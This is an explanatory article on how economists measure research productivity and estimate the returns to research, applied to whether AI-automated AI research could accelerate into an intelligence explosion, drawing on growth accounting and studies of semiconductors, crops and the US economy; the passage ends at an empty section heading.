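# AI research productivity compared with human research, and how the returns to AI-driven research are estimated

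## What research productivity means and how growth accounting measures it

Research productivity is the amount of progress per unit of research effort. Effort can be measured in researchers, dollars, hours or computing power, and the choice of unit may change the result of a comparison. Economists use the concept to explain why technology advances and income grows with it. More recently, they and AI researchers have applied the same tools to AI research, because AI systems now do a good part of that research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) observe in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them, which was not the case a year earlier.

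Discussions of AI research productivity often conflate two questions. The first is whether an AI system can produce more research progress than a human researcher for the same money, time or computing power. The second is how strongly progress responds when research effort grows, whether humans or AI systems supply it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a separate term for each. R&D automatability means that AI can autonomously make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at an equal cost. Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI systems are enough to keep speeding up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or training compute. As an example of the confusion, they cite the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, an intelligence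 explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

Two hypothetical cases show that the cost of AI research does not by itself determine whether progress speeds up. In the first, a laboratory pays $500,000 for a year of human research, and an AI system does the same work for $50,000, so the same budget buys ten times as much research. But AI software becomes only about 40 percent more efficient each time the total research ever done on it doubles. After each doubling, the laboratory can run 40 percent more AI researchers on its chips, but the next doubling requires twice as much work. Each doubling therefore takes about 40 percent longer than the last, and the initial burst of progress from cheaper research fades. In the second case, an AI researcher costs ten times as much as a human, but each doubling of total research makes the software four times as efficient. The laboratory would save money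 by hiring humans, but if AI systems did all the research anyway, each doubling would take half as long as the last.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million AI researchers, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. OpenAI could generate roughly ten trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) in a day, and models produced about half a million in AI research tests lasting up to eight hours. Chan and colleagues divide the first figure by the second, and the result could be ten times too high or too low. Whether such a workforce would keep accelerating progress depends, in their analysis, on the returns to its research, for which they need separate evidence.

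### Growth accounting

Economists usually measure productivity with growth accounting, a method from the study of national economies. They split the growth of output among the inputs they can measure, mainly labour and capital (such as buildings and equipment), and attribute the rest to total factor productivity, or TFP. The split depends on each input's elasticity, which is the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) describes the standard shortcut of using the share of wages in national income as labour's elasticity and the remaining share as capital's, which assumes that doubling both inputs would exactly double output.

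Suppose wages make up two-thirds of income, and in one year output grows by 3 percent, labour by 1 percent and capital by 3 percent. Labour accounts for about 0.7 percentage points of the growth and capital for 1 point. The remaining 1.3 points are TFP growth.

Nobody observes that remainder directly. It includes the effects of better technology, but also of every input that statisticians left out or mismeasured, and the error can be large. Erdil and colleagues compare two estimates of China's TFP growth after 1978. TFP grew by 3.6 percent a year according to official output data, but hardly at all according to a series that puts Chinese output in 1978 higher. This disagreement would carry over into any estimate of the returns to research that compares research effort with TFP.

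Some economists extend growth accounting to explain TFP itself, which requires a theory of how research produces ideas. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014) treats TFP as a stock of ideas and infers that stock from the size of the population and the share of workers who do research. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, uses a similar method and finds that population growth explains only about a fifth of US growth since 1950. He attributes most of the rest to more schooling, less misallocation of resources and a worldwide rise in the share of people doing research.

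### Research as a production process

*Are ideas getting harder to find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) uses the simplest such theory, in which growth equals the effective number of researchers times their research productivity. Growth here means proportional improvement. The paper's best-known case is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. By the time of the study, sustaining that doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The pace of doubling had stayed about the same, so by this measure each researcher's productivity had fallen to less than an eighteenth of its earlier value. The same doubling had become harder to achieve, which does not imply that the engineers had become less able.

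Multiplication records the decline but gives no reason for it. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, supplied an equation that builds the reason in. Many growth models of the time implied that an economy with more researchers should grow permanently faster, and Jones argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicted them. His modified model contains what has become the standard idea production function:

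dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, R is research effort at a given moment, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. The growth rate of A is (dA/dt)/A, which equals δ R^λ A^(−β).

The constant δ sets the general productivity of researchers. If δ doubles, the same researchers, starting from the same level of technology, make progress twice as fast.

The duplication exponent λ determines how much the rate of discovery rises when more people do research at once. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes its effect as stepping on toes, because two teams chase the same idea or lose time coordinating. As the exponent of a power function, λ is an elasticity. At λ = 0.75, one percent more researchers raise the rate of discovery by about 0.75 percent, and twice as many raise it by 68 percent, whereas a proportional increase would be 100 percent. Ord keeps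 λ at or below 1, though Jones's 2021 review permits any positive value.

The difficulty exponent β sets how much past progress slows later growth, an effect Ord compares to fishing out a pond. With β = 0, ideas don't get harder to find, and a constant staff sustains a constant growth rate. With β = 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate the same staff can achieve, and with β = 2 each doubling cuts it to a quarter. When β is between 0 and 1, past discoveries make it easier to add a given absolute amount to A, even though percentage gains shrink, but when β is above 1, absolute gains get harder too.

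Erdil and colleagues say that for the equation to apply, steady exponential growth in research effort should produce steady exponential growth in A, perhaps after a period of adjustment. If it does not, the analyst may have chosen the wrong measure for A, and the logarithm or exponential of that measure might work better. Analysts of AI have to make this choice because people may report progress as a test score or as the factor by which computing costs fell.

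### The returns to research

Both exponents matter, but much of the argument about AI turns on their ratio, r = λ/β, the returns to research. Its meaning comes out when one adds up progress over time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) integrates the equation and obtains

A(t)^β = A(0)^β + βδ ∫ R^λ dt

Once the starting level is small relative to the total, A^β is proportional to accumulated research, discounted for duplication. If research effort doubles at every date, the integral grows by a factor of 2^λ, so A grows by a factor of 2^(λ/β), meaning that it doubles r times. When r is 2, doubling cumulative effort doubles the technology level twice, and when r is 0.5, it produces half a doubling, which is the 40 percent increase in the laboratory example.

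A team that doubles its cumulative effort by working for longer, without a larger staff, avoids the duplication penalty and gets 1/β doublings. But if effort has been growing exponentially for a long time, cumulative effort doubles only when the staff has doubled too, so r is the correct number of doublings.

When A and R both grow at steady rates, r follows in three lines:

1. The growth rate of A equals δ R^λ A^(−β), and under steady growth it is constant.
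2. The logarithm of a constant does not change over time, so λ × (growth rate of R) − β × (growth rate of A) = 0.
3. Hence r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) ÷ (growth rate of R).

*The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* reports that the stock of ideas grew by 1.61 percent a year and research effort by 4.2 percent, a ratio of 0.38. At that ratio, doubling the level of technology takes about six times the research effort.

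Erdil and colleagues call this the naive method and recommend it only for back-of-the-envelope work. Any error in either growth rate carries over to the estimate of r. In computer chess, for instance, R could count only the people who work on the leading chess engines, or everyone who does research on game-playing programs. A narrow field often grows faster when it is young, because it starts from a lower base. The narrow count then makes R grow faster, which lowers the estimate of r for the same progress in chess.

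Even better data on steady trends would identify only the ratio λ/β, not λ and β separately. If both exponents are multiplied by the same number and δ is adjusted, the equation fits the same two growth rates equally well. Jones's 2021 review finds the US aggregate data roughly consistent with β of about 3 if λ is 1, a ratio of 0.33. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, a ratio of 0.31. Data from a long period of smooth growth would hardly distinguish these pairs. But if research effort suddenly rose tenfold, as it might if AI researchers arrived in large numbers, the rate of discovery would immediately rise tenfold with λ = 1 and less than sixfold with λ = 0.75.

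Estimating the exponents separately requires data from periods when growth speeds up or slows down. Erdil and colleagues point out that, even with noiseless data, estimating three unknowns (λ, β and δ) takes at least three periods in which both the growth of A and the research input are known. Modellers who lack such data assume one exponent and calculate the other. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, takes λ = 0.4 and returns of 1.25 and divides the first by the second to get β = 0.32, so any error in the assumed λ carries over to β.

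### Algorithmic efficiency and the uses of computing power

For AI, most of the literature measures the level of technology, A, by algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance. If a new training method reaches an old result with half the computation, A doubles. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. By 2026, a model trained with better algorithms could match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text with 1/700 of the training computation needed in 2019, so A rose 700-fold on this measure. Cunningham and colleagues add that a fuller accounting would also cover performance on practical tasks and the way some gains depend on the scale of training.

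Effective compute is physical computing power, or compute, multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A laboratory that doubles its chips and halves the computation its software needs quadruples its effective compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses effective compute to count AI researchers. If algorithmic efficiency, A, starts at 1 and one AI researcher initially takes c units of compute to run, then K units of compute can run AK/c researchers. Better software therefore enlarges the research workforce without new chips, which is how the returns to research affect AI labour.

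AI companies use compute for three purposes. Training compute is used to make the final model. Inference compute runs trained models, including any AI researchers. Experimental compute, which Whitfill and Wu call research compute, is used to test research ideas. A software improvement may not help all three equally. Chan and colleagues note that more efficient inference directly provides more AI researchers, whereas more efficient training yields a more capable model, and it is unclear how many extra researchers a given gain in capability is worth. Existing estimates of r for AI nonetheless use training efficiency.

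Research effort in AI combines human researchers, AI researchers and experiments, and r depends on which of these inputs the analyst allows to grow. Bloom and colleagues measured effort by R&D spending, as Chan and colleagues note, so the resulting figures reflect more equipment as well as more people. Chan and colleagues hold compute roughly constant and let only labour grow, which gives a lower r. Applying a value of r estimated from research budgets to a world with many more AI researchers but no new chips would therefore overstate the returns.

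### Other authors' symbols

Authors disagree about letters, and sometimes use one letter for quite different things.

| Source | Symbol | Meaning in terms of λ, β and r |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, 2021 review (alternative form) | φ | 1 − β |
| Whitfill and Wu | φ | 1 − β |
| *GATE* | φ with subscript S | β |
| Cunningham and colleagues | elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A, in the Jones model | 1 − β |
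| *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* | γ | r, with λ = 1 |
| Ord | r | 1 + λ − β |

Ord's r is the most likely to mislead. It is the exponent on A once AI systems supply all the research labour and their number rises in proportion to A. Both Ord's r and the ratio λ/β pass 1 at the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, but their values generally differ elsewhere. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the ratio is 2 and Ord's r is 1.5. With λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, the ratio is 0.31 and Ord's r is −0.65, even though research still yields progress.

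## When AI research would speed itself up

If AI systems did all the research using a fixed stock of chips, each improvement to their software would also increase the research effort going into the next one. Progress still might not speed up, because the next improvement may be harder to find. The idea production function shows which effect is larger, provided that neither experiments nor human-only tasks hold the research back.

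1. Fixed chips can run a number of AI researchers proportional to algorithmic efficiency. Research effort R is therefore a constant times A.
2. Substituting this into dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β) gives dA/dt = k A^(1+λ−β), where k combines the constants.
3. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, k A^(λ−β).
4. The growth rate rises with A only if λ is greater than β, which means that r = λ/β is greater than 1.

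When r is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. Cunningham and colleagues label this case "fizzling out", though A never stops growing in the model. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, for example, A eventually grows as the tenth power of time, which is slower than any exponential. When r is exactly 1, the larger workforce offsets the greater difficulty, and A grows exponentially.

When r is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising, and A reaches infinity after 1/((λ−β)g), where g is the initial growth rate. Chan and colleagues don't treat this as a forecast, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence, hardware runs at a finite speed, and r must eventually drop below 1 as software approaches its physical limits.

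If A measures training efficiency, step 1 is only an assumption. Suppose a 1 percent gain in A raises research effort by s percent. The same substitution then gives the condition s × r > 1, so with r = 1.25 progress accelerates only if s is above 0.8. Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition. They add up the elasticities along every path by which a higher A affects dA/dt, and progress accelerates if the total exceeds 1. In the simple case above, the total is (1−β) + λ. They warn that elasticities can change, so progress may accelerate for a time and then stop accelerating.

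In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) work out a case in which a developer deliberately lowers s by moving AI researchers from capabilities work to other work, such as safety. Moving a constant share only delays the acceleration, because research effort remains proportional to A. To bring progress back to a steady exponential, the developer would have to move a growing share. If r is about 1.39, that share would be 47 percent of the workforce by the time A had risen tenfold and 85 percent by the time it had risen a thousandfold.

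### How sharply progress accelerates

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes x = 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. If x is below 1, the doubling times shrink geometrically, and infinitely many doublings together take 1/(1−x) times as long as the first.

| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | All doublings together relative to the first | Rise in A before its growth rate is ten times the initial rate |
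|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 1.25 | 0.95 | 18.5 | about 3 trillion-fold |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.87 | 7.7 | 100,000-fold |
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 0.76 | 4.2 | about 370-fold |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.07 | no finite total | never happens |

The top row uses the exponents from *GATE*. The third row is a worked example by Chan and colleagues in which λ is above 1, which implies that researchers help one another more than they get in one another's way. The top two rows have the same r, but progress accelerates much more sharply in one than in the other. The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, and λ − β determines how sharply, so speed can't be forecast from an estimate of r alone.

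Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, their figure for how long software improvements now take to double training efficiency. All the doublings would then take about seven years in the top row, just under three years in the second and 19 months in the third. In their own example, they calculate that after nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as it is today, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

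The last column seems to me the more sobering one for anybody who rests a case on r being slightly above 1.

With *GATE*'s exponents, software would have to become about three trillion times as efficient before its growth rate was ten times the initial rate. If physical limits cap efficiency gains below that, growth would still accelerate, but too little to matter much.

Li and colleagues also consider improvements that arrive in jumps at random times instead of continuously. The threshold stays at r = 1, but the date when the series ends becomes uncertain. With the exponents of Chan and colleagues and an initial growth rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months, the series has a 90 percent probability of ending in 15.5 to 17.9 months if each improvement is 1 percent. If each improvement doubles A, the range widens to about 10 to 32 months.

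### From Good's machine to growth models

Good's 1965 argument contained no such threshold. He reasoned that a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. The argument leaves open how much better each successor is and how long it takes to build. If each improvement were half the size of the previous one, every machine would have a better successor, but their capability would still level off.

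In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff supplied the missing quantities in a toy model, which Ord describes. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that AI researchers running on those computers take over the work that keeps the doubling going. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, and the one after that takes six months, so infinitely many fit into four years. In the idea production function, this corresponds to λ − β = 1. But the model assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work, which the history of Moore's Law contradicts. Hans Moravec, another computer scientist, later found that infinitely many generations of machines can fit into a finite time even if speed doesn't double with each one. It is enough for the nth generation to be n² times as fast as the first, though n times as fast is not enough.

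A separate line of work began with studies of population growth. Li and colleagues recount that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to two millennia of world population and calculated that population would reach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. In 1993, Michael Kremer found that population had historically grown at a rate roughly proportional to its size, and he modelled population and technology as each increasing the other. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) added automation to this line of work and derived conditions under which automation could make growth accelerate or explode. Cunningham and colleagues therefore treat the paper as a foundation of the economics of self-improving AI.

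Full automation alone does not meet those conditions, because it does not change β. If λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, and AI systems raise research effort tenfold on the day they take over, the growth rate of A immediately jumps to 2.5 times its old level. It then falls by about 7 percent with each doubling of A, even though the AI workforce keeps growing.

It would still stay above the old level until A had risen 10,000-fold. An r below 1 therefore rules out self-sustaining acceleration but not a long period of very fast progress. Ord makes a similar point about danger, noting that if AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, each year would bring a decade of progress.

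### Ord's argument about infinite growth

In the equation dA/dt = k A^p, with p = 1 + λ − β, growth is exponential only when p is exactly 1. Any p above 1 makes A reach infinity at a finite date, so the equation does not allow growth that is faster than exponential but stays finite at every date. Ord argued in August 2026 that this gap comes from making dA/dt proportional to a power of A, which is convenient but only one of many possible formulas.

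He replaces the power with a general function, so that dA/dt = f(A). The time needed to climb a small step dA is dA/f(A), and the time needed to climb all the way to infinity is the sum of those steps:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting level to infinity

A grows faster than every exponential only if f(A)/A increases without limit. It reaches infinity at a finite date only if the integral of 1/f(A) is also finite, which is a stricter requirement. In both cases f(A) must stay positive, or growth stops. The function f(A) = A log A meets only the weaker requirement, because the integral is then log(log A), which rises extremely slowly but has no upper bound.

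In this case, the logarithm of A grows exponentially. If A starts at 10 and its logarithm doubles every year, A is 100 after one year, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three. A grows faster than any exponential but is still finite at every date.

Ord suggests how such a formula might arise. If AI researchers learn a little from one another, so that each of A researchers contributes in proportion to log A, total progress is proportional to A log A. Ray Kurzweil proposed the same formula in 2003, partly because it avoids infinity. But Ord concedes that the zone between exponential growth and a vertical asymptote is narrow, and that duplicated work or ideas becoming harder to find could easily push growth out of it.

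Feedback takes time because a better AI system contributes to research only after somebody has designed, trained and deployed it. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If the generation time can never fall below some minimum, only finitely many generations fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount to A, so A cannot reach infinity at a finite date, even if every generation squares it.

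For a vertical asymptote, two things have to be true:

- The generation times must add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period.
- The improvements must add up to infinity, though each may be smaller than the one before.

Solomonoff's sequence of two years, one year, six months and so on passes the test on generation times. A sequence of one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on fails because its sum has no limit, and larger improvements cannot make up for that. In one of Ord's examples, each generation multiplies A by 2^A, but there is no asymptote because generation times shrink only as 1/n. In another, the nth generation adds only 1/n to A, but A still reaches infinity at a finite date because generation times shrink as 1/n^1.01.

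Generation time differs from doubling time, which most growth models use. Suppose every generation takes three months, and A doubles once in the first generation, twice in the second and four times in the third. The doubling time falls from three months to six weeks and then to three weeks, and keeps falling towards zero. A stays finite because each generation still takes three months.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops may take only seconds, such as an AI system rewriting the software that surrounds it. But these loops change only a small part of what makes a system good at research, and he expects them to run out of improvements if the model itself stays the same. Designing better training takes months, and developing a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. He considers it plausible that growth would accelerate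 while generation times fell from human to machine speed, settle into a fast exponential when they could fall no further, and flatten as A neared a ceiling.

How much Ord's argument matters depends on the definition of an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues define it as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time, which Ord's argument implies is much harder to achieve. Chan and colleagues define it as years of advances happening within months or less, which doesn't require capabilities to go to infinity.

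### Retraining and other delays

Li and colleagues put a fixed delay into the idea production function and reached a less calming result than Ord's fast exponential. In their model the workforce depends on the level of A some time D ago, while the difficulty of new ideas depends on A today. Writing B for A^β simplifies the equation to

dB/dt = C × B(t − D)^r

where C is a constant. They prove that no fixed delay, however short, lets A reach infinity at a finite date, whatever the value of r. But if r is above 1, growth still outruns every exponential: in the long run, the logarithm of A multiplies by r in each period of length D. With a delay of three months and r of 1.386, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months.

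Ord assumes that each generation improves A by the same proportion, which produces steady exponential growth. In the model of Li and colleagues, a larger workforce makes each proportional improvement larger than the last, until something outside the model stops this. Therefore, r = 1 remains the threshold above which growth accelerates, even with the delay. Their proof assumes that all feedback passes through the delay, so it does not cover systems in which some improvements take effect at once.

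The obvious source of delay for AI is training, and Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more. Eth and Davidson (2025) had already considered this obstacle in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* and concluded that developers might get around it. One way is to shorten the runs, since more efficient training reaches a given capability level sooner. Another is to keep improving the same model after its initial training, which Chan and colleagues also mention. Ord accepts that shorter runs would speed up the loop but expects them to reach a minimum length.

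Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note that predates Ord's paper, tried to estimate how much retraining would slow AI progress. It tentatively concluded that progress would still accelerate, but more slowly. In its spreadsheet model, the acceleration takes about three times as long with retraining if the initial training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30 days. Except at very extreme parameter values, the acceleration takes more than ten months in the 100-day case and more than seven in the 30-day case.

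The note's theoretical analysis predicted a smaller slowdown because it assumed that runs had already become very short by the time the spreadsheet model begins. The disagreement with Ord is mainly about that assumption. A developer can use a gain in training efficiency to get the same model sooner or a better model in the same time, but cannot use the whole gain for both. If competition pushes developers towards better models, runs may stay long even as training becomes more efficient.

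Delays also make acceleration hard to recognise. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents another model with delayed feedback, in which the length of the delay determines how soon one can tell which regime applies. A general speedup in development strengthens both the feedback and the forces that dampen it, so rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that AI research is speeding itself up.

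Li and colleagues consider an observer who sees every improvement as it arrives and knows the initial rate, which is a far better position than any real observer has. Their approximate formula implies that this observer needs about eight improvements to tell acceleration from steady growth with a 5 percent error rate, if each improvement doubles A and the exponents are those of Chan and colleagues. By then only about a tenth of the expected time remains.

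Ord goes further, arguing that such tests cannot show whether A reaches infinity without an assumption about the formula for f(A), because they cover only a limited range and the answer depends on how f(A) behaves over its whole range. He still counts an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and he recommends that AI companies report their generation times.

### Growth in efficiency and growth in intelligence

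All these calculations treat A as efficiency. When A doubles, the same chips run twice as many AI researchers of the same intelligence. Ord therefore calls the process an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent and would presumably do so where that was more productive. But a lower bound on the amount of research labour does not establish how intelligent the resulting systems would be.

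Chan and colleagues note that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. If so, gains in capability could add more to research than the models account for, and millions of copies of a mediocre researcher might not achieve much. Ord adds that even unlimited computing power might not make current systems good at everything. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a program can check the answer, and performance may level off on other tasks.

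A model of growing intelligence would need a scale for intelligence, but there is no agreed scale. Chess programs improve roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating of playing strength, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. The choice of scale can therefore determine whether progress is faster than exponential. It has much less effect on whether progress reaches infinity, because a quantity and its logarithm go to infinity together.

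Scales with a natural maximum are an exception. If a system's accuracy reaches 100 percent, its average time between failures becomes infinite, although nothing extraordinary has happened. Ord thinks the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has a similar weakness. The time horizon measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, and it could become infinite for a system that never fails at the kinds of task tested but lacks other abilities.

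The philosophical paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* concerns the claim that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate and cause a discontinuity in human history. An r above 1 for software efficiency would not establish that claim. A *Summary* of the paper cites Thompson and colleagues (2022), who found that exponential improvements in hardware produced only linear gains in performance.

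If software efficiency worked the same way, performance would rise with the logarithm of A, at a speed proportional to A's growth rate. Improvement would then speed up when r was above 1 and slow down when r was below 1, so the same threshold would apply to performance. It would not apply to an ability with a hard ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this case, in which algorithmic efficiency accelerates while AI capabilities do not.

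## What economy-wide studies say about returns to research

Whether r is above or below 1 has to be measured, and the longest records come from outside AI. Bloom and colleagues compared research effort with progress in the US economy, semiconductors, farming, medicine and several hundred companies, and concluded that ideas were getting harder to find everywhere they looked. Many AI forecasts use exponents from this work. But the same method gives an r of about 0.3 for the economy and about 5 for computer chips, so forecasters first have to decide whether AI is more like the economy or more like chips.

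### Counting researchers and ideas

Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly educated worker. The result is a number of "effective researchers", which is a measure of spending relative to wages rather than a count of people. If a company spends $10 million a year on research and such a worker earns $100,000, the company has 100 effective researchers. If both figures later double, it still has 100.

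In a March 2018 presentation of the paper, Bloom and colleagues give two reasons for adjusting research spending by a wage rather than by inflation alone. First, a scientist who earns twice as much counts as two, which makes some allowance for talent. Second, adjusting for inflation alone would create a spurious decline in research productivity. Research budgets rise as an economy gets richer, even if the same number of people do research and keep growth at the same rate. Growth per inflation-adjusted dollar would then fall, even though discoveries had not become harder to make.

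Bloom and colleagues measure research output as proportional improvement, such as TFP growth or the growth of crop yields. Nobody observes ideas directly, so they define a constant flow of ideas as one that produces constant percentage growth. With λ = 1, research productivity (growth per researcher) falls by β percent whenever A rises by 1 percent, so dividing the annual percentage fall in research productivity by the annual percentage growth of A gives β.

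The *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) measures economy-wide research spending as investment in "intellectual property products" from the national accounts. A simple count of US researchers rises by a very similar amount, and research productivity falls about as much or more when the count includes other rich countries.

### The US economy

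Between the 1930s and the 2000s, US research effort rose 23-fold, or 4.3 percent a year, while research productivity fell 41-fold. TFP growth therefore slowed to a little over half its 1930s rate. Judging by the β of 3.4 that Bloom and colleagues presented in 2018, TFP growth averaged about 1.6 percent a year over the period.

Dividing 1.6 by 4.3, as if growth had been steady, gives an r of 0.37. Taking the inverse of β gives 0.29, which is lower because this method attributes the slowdown in growth to ideas becoming harder to find. If r is 0.29, doubling the level of technology would take about 11 times the research effort.

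A rougher comparison leads to the same conclusion. Technology roughly tripled while research effort rose 23-fold. If r were 1, both would have risen by the same factor.

The 2018 presentation gives these results for the other fields. The last column is the inverse of β, which equals r if λ is 1.

| Field | Annual fall in research productivity | β | r if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 5.3% | 3.4 | 0.29 |
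| Semiconductors (Moore's Law) | 6.8% | 0.2 | about 5 |
| Seeds for four crops | 5.5% | 4.8 | 0.21 |
| New drugs | 3.5% | none given | none |
| Deaths from cancer and heart disease | 5.6% | none given | none |
| Publicly traded companies | 11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |

### Why semiconductors look so different

Research productivity fell faster in semiconductors than in the economy as a whole, yet r is about 17 times as high. Transistor density grew by about 35 percent a year, and research effort by about 6.8 percent. Dividing 35 by 6.8 gives an r of about 5, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of density. Bloom and colleagues remark that semiconductors show the weakest diminishing returns of the cases they studied. Research productivity fell quickly only because density doubled so often.

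Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on an earlier version of the study, objects to calling this "harder". Chip density had doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, a roughly 32-million-fold increase. The next doubling would add as much density as all the earlier ones combined and would take about 25 times as many researchers as the first, so each researcher was adding more than a million times as much density as one in 1970. This is consistent with a β of 0.2, at which absolute gains get easier while percentage gains get harder.

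The estimate of r also depends on which companies one includes, though it stays well above 1 in every version. Bloom and colleagues allocate the research budgets of more than 30 companies according to the share of their patents that concern semiconductors. With a narrow allocation, effort rises 8-fold and r is about 7, while a broad one gives a 26-fold rise and an r of about 4.6. If Intel alone represents the industry, effort rises 347-fold and r drops to 2.6. Industry totals can't show whether ideas got harder to find or some companies got worse at finding them, a question raised on the blog Nintil.

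The estimate of r also depends on how output is measured. When Bloom and colleagues replace density with the TFP of semiconductor manufacturing, β is about 0.3 and r about 3. Measuring technology by the square root of A instead of A halves its growth rate, and therefore halves r, so a value of r means little unless the measure of technology is specified. For the argument about AI software, the relevant measure is one that doubles when the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. There is no particular reason to think that transistor density or TFP is equivalent to that measure.

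### Crops, medicine and companies

Bloom and colleagues measure crop technology by average yield per acre on US farms. Research effort on corn seed rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, while research productivity fell 52-fold. If research on herbicides and pesticides is also counted, effort rose only about 5-fold and research productivity fell 12-fold. For cotton, including that research turns a fall in research productivity into a rise, which makes β negative and r meaningless.

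The 2019 appendix recalculates these values with a wage that rises one percentage point a year faster. Corn's r is then 0.16 with seed research alone and 0.26 with the broader count. For US agriculture as a whole, measured by TFP, r is 0.63 with American research and 0.37 with worldwide research, though the worldwide series starts ten years later. All of these values are below 1, but the highest is about four times the lowest.

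The medical data don't provide an estimate of r. Spending on drug research rose about 15-fold between 1970 and 2015, while the number of new drugs approved each year showed little trend. Bloom and colleagues measure the output of drug research by the number of approvals rather than by a percentage improvement, so there is no growth rate of A to divide by. They also compare the years of life saved from three diseases with the number of scientific publications about them. For all cancers together, research productivity barely fell when they counted every publication, but fell almost 5-fold when they counted only clinical trials.

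The companies come closest to the threshold, with an r of about 0.9, but they are weak evidence because Bloom and colleagues measure each company's output by the growth of its sales, stock-market value or employment. A company can increase its sales by taking customers from a rival, without improving technology.

### How wrong could the economy-wide figure be?

Technology tripled while research effort rose 23-fold. If r were 1, technology would also have risen 23-fold, to about seven times the level it reached. The published objections can be judged by how much of that gap they would explain.

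Statisticians may have missed part of the growth in TFP, for instance by undervaluing new products. Bloom and colleagues accept that growth may be mismeasured but say the error would have to be substantial. For r to be 1, the true level of technology would have had to rise 23-fold, seven times as much as the official data show. That seems far too much to have gone unnoticed, though a smaller error could easily move r from 0.3 to 0.4.

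Researchers may also have become less able on average as research expanded. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) cites Ekerdt and Wu (2024) as showing that measured research productivity falls while people of differing ability move from production into innovation. The fall is temporary and ends when the movement ends. If average ability did fall, part of the measured decline in research productivity reflects who became a researcher rather than how hard ideas were to find.

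Bloom and colleagues considered that the average graduate may have become less talented as more people went to college, in which case the graduate wage understates the cost of a worker of constant quality. Dividing research spending by a wage that is too low overstates the number of effective researchers. With a faster-growing wage that corrects for this, β for the economy falls to 2.5 and r rises to 0.40. When they divide by GDP per person instead, β is 2.6 and r is 0.38. For r to reach 1, the average researcher would have had to become about seven times less effective, beyond any decline already reflected in lower pay. Copies of one AI system all have the same ability, so the appropriate r for AI is the one for researchers of constant quality, which is probably somewhat above the uncorrected figure.

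A third dispute is over whether national totals are misleading. Economists who defended constant returns to research had argued that they are, because the number of products may grow as fast as the number of researchers. Each product would then get the same research as before and improve at the same rate, so total research would rise without any speedup in improvement. Bloom and colleagues therefore studied individual products, and found that research effort rose while research productivity fell.

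Economy-wide data, which include new products, also show a large fall in research productivity. Data on existing products alone can't establish this, because productivity could fall in every existing line and still be constant for the whole economy if new lines take over, as when electricity replaced steam engines. Bloom and colleagues also doubt that inventing new products could be the one exception. It would be an odd coincidence if the only kind of research with constant productivity were also the only kind on which effort wasn't growing.

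### Are ideas or growth harder to find?

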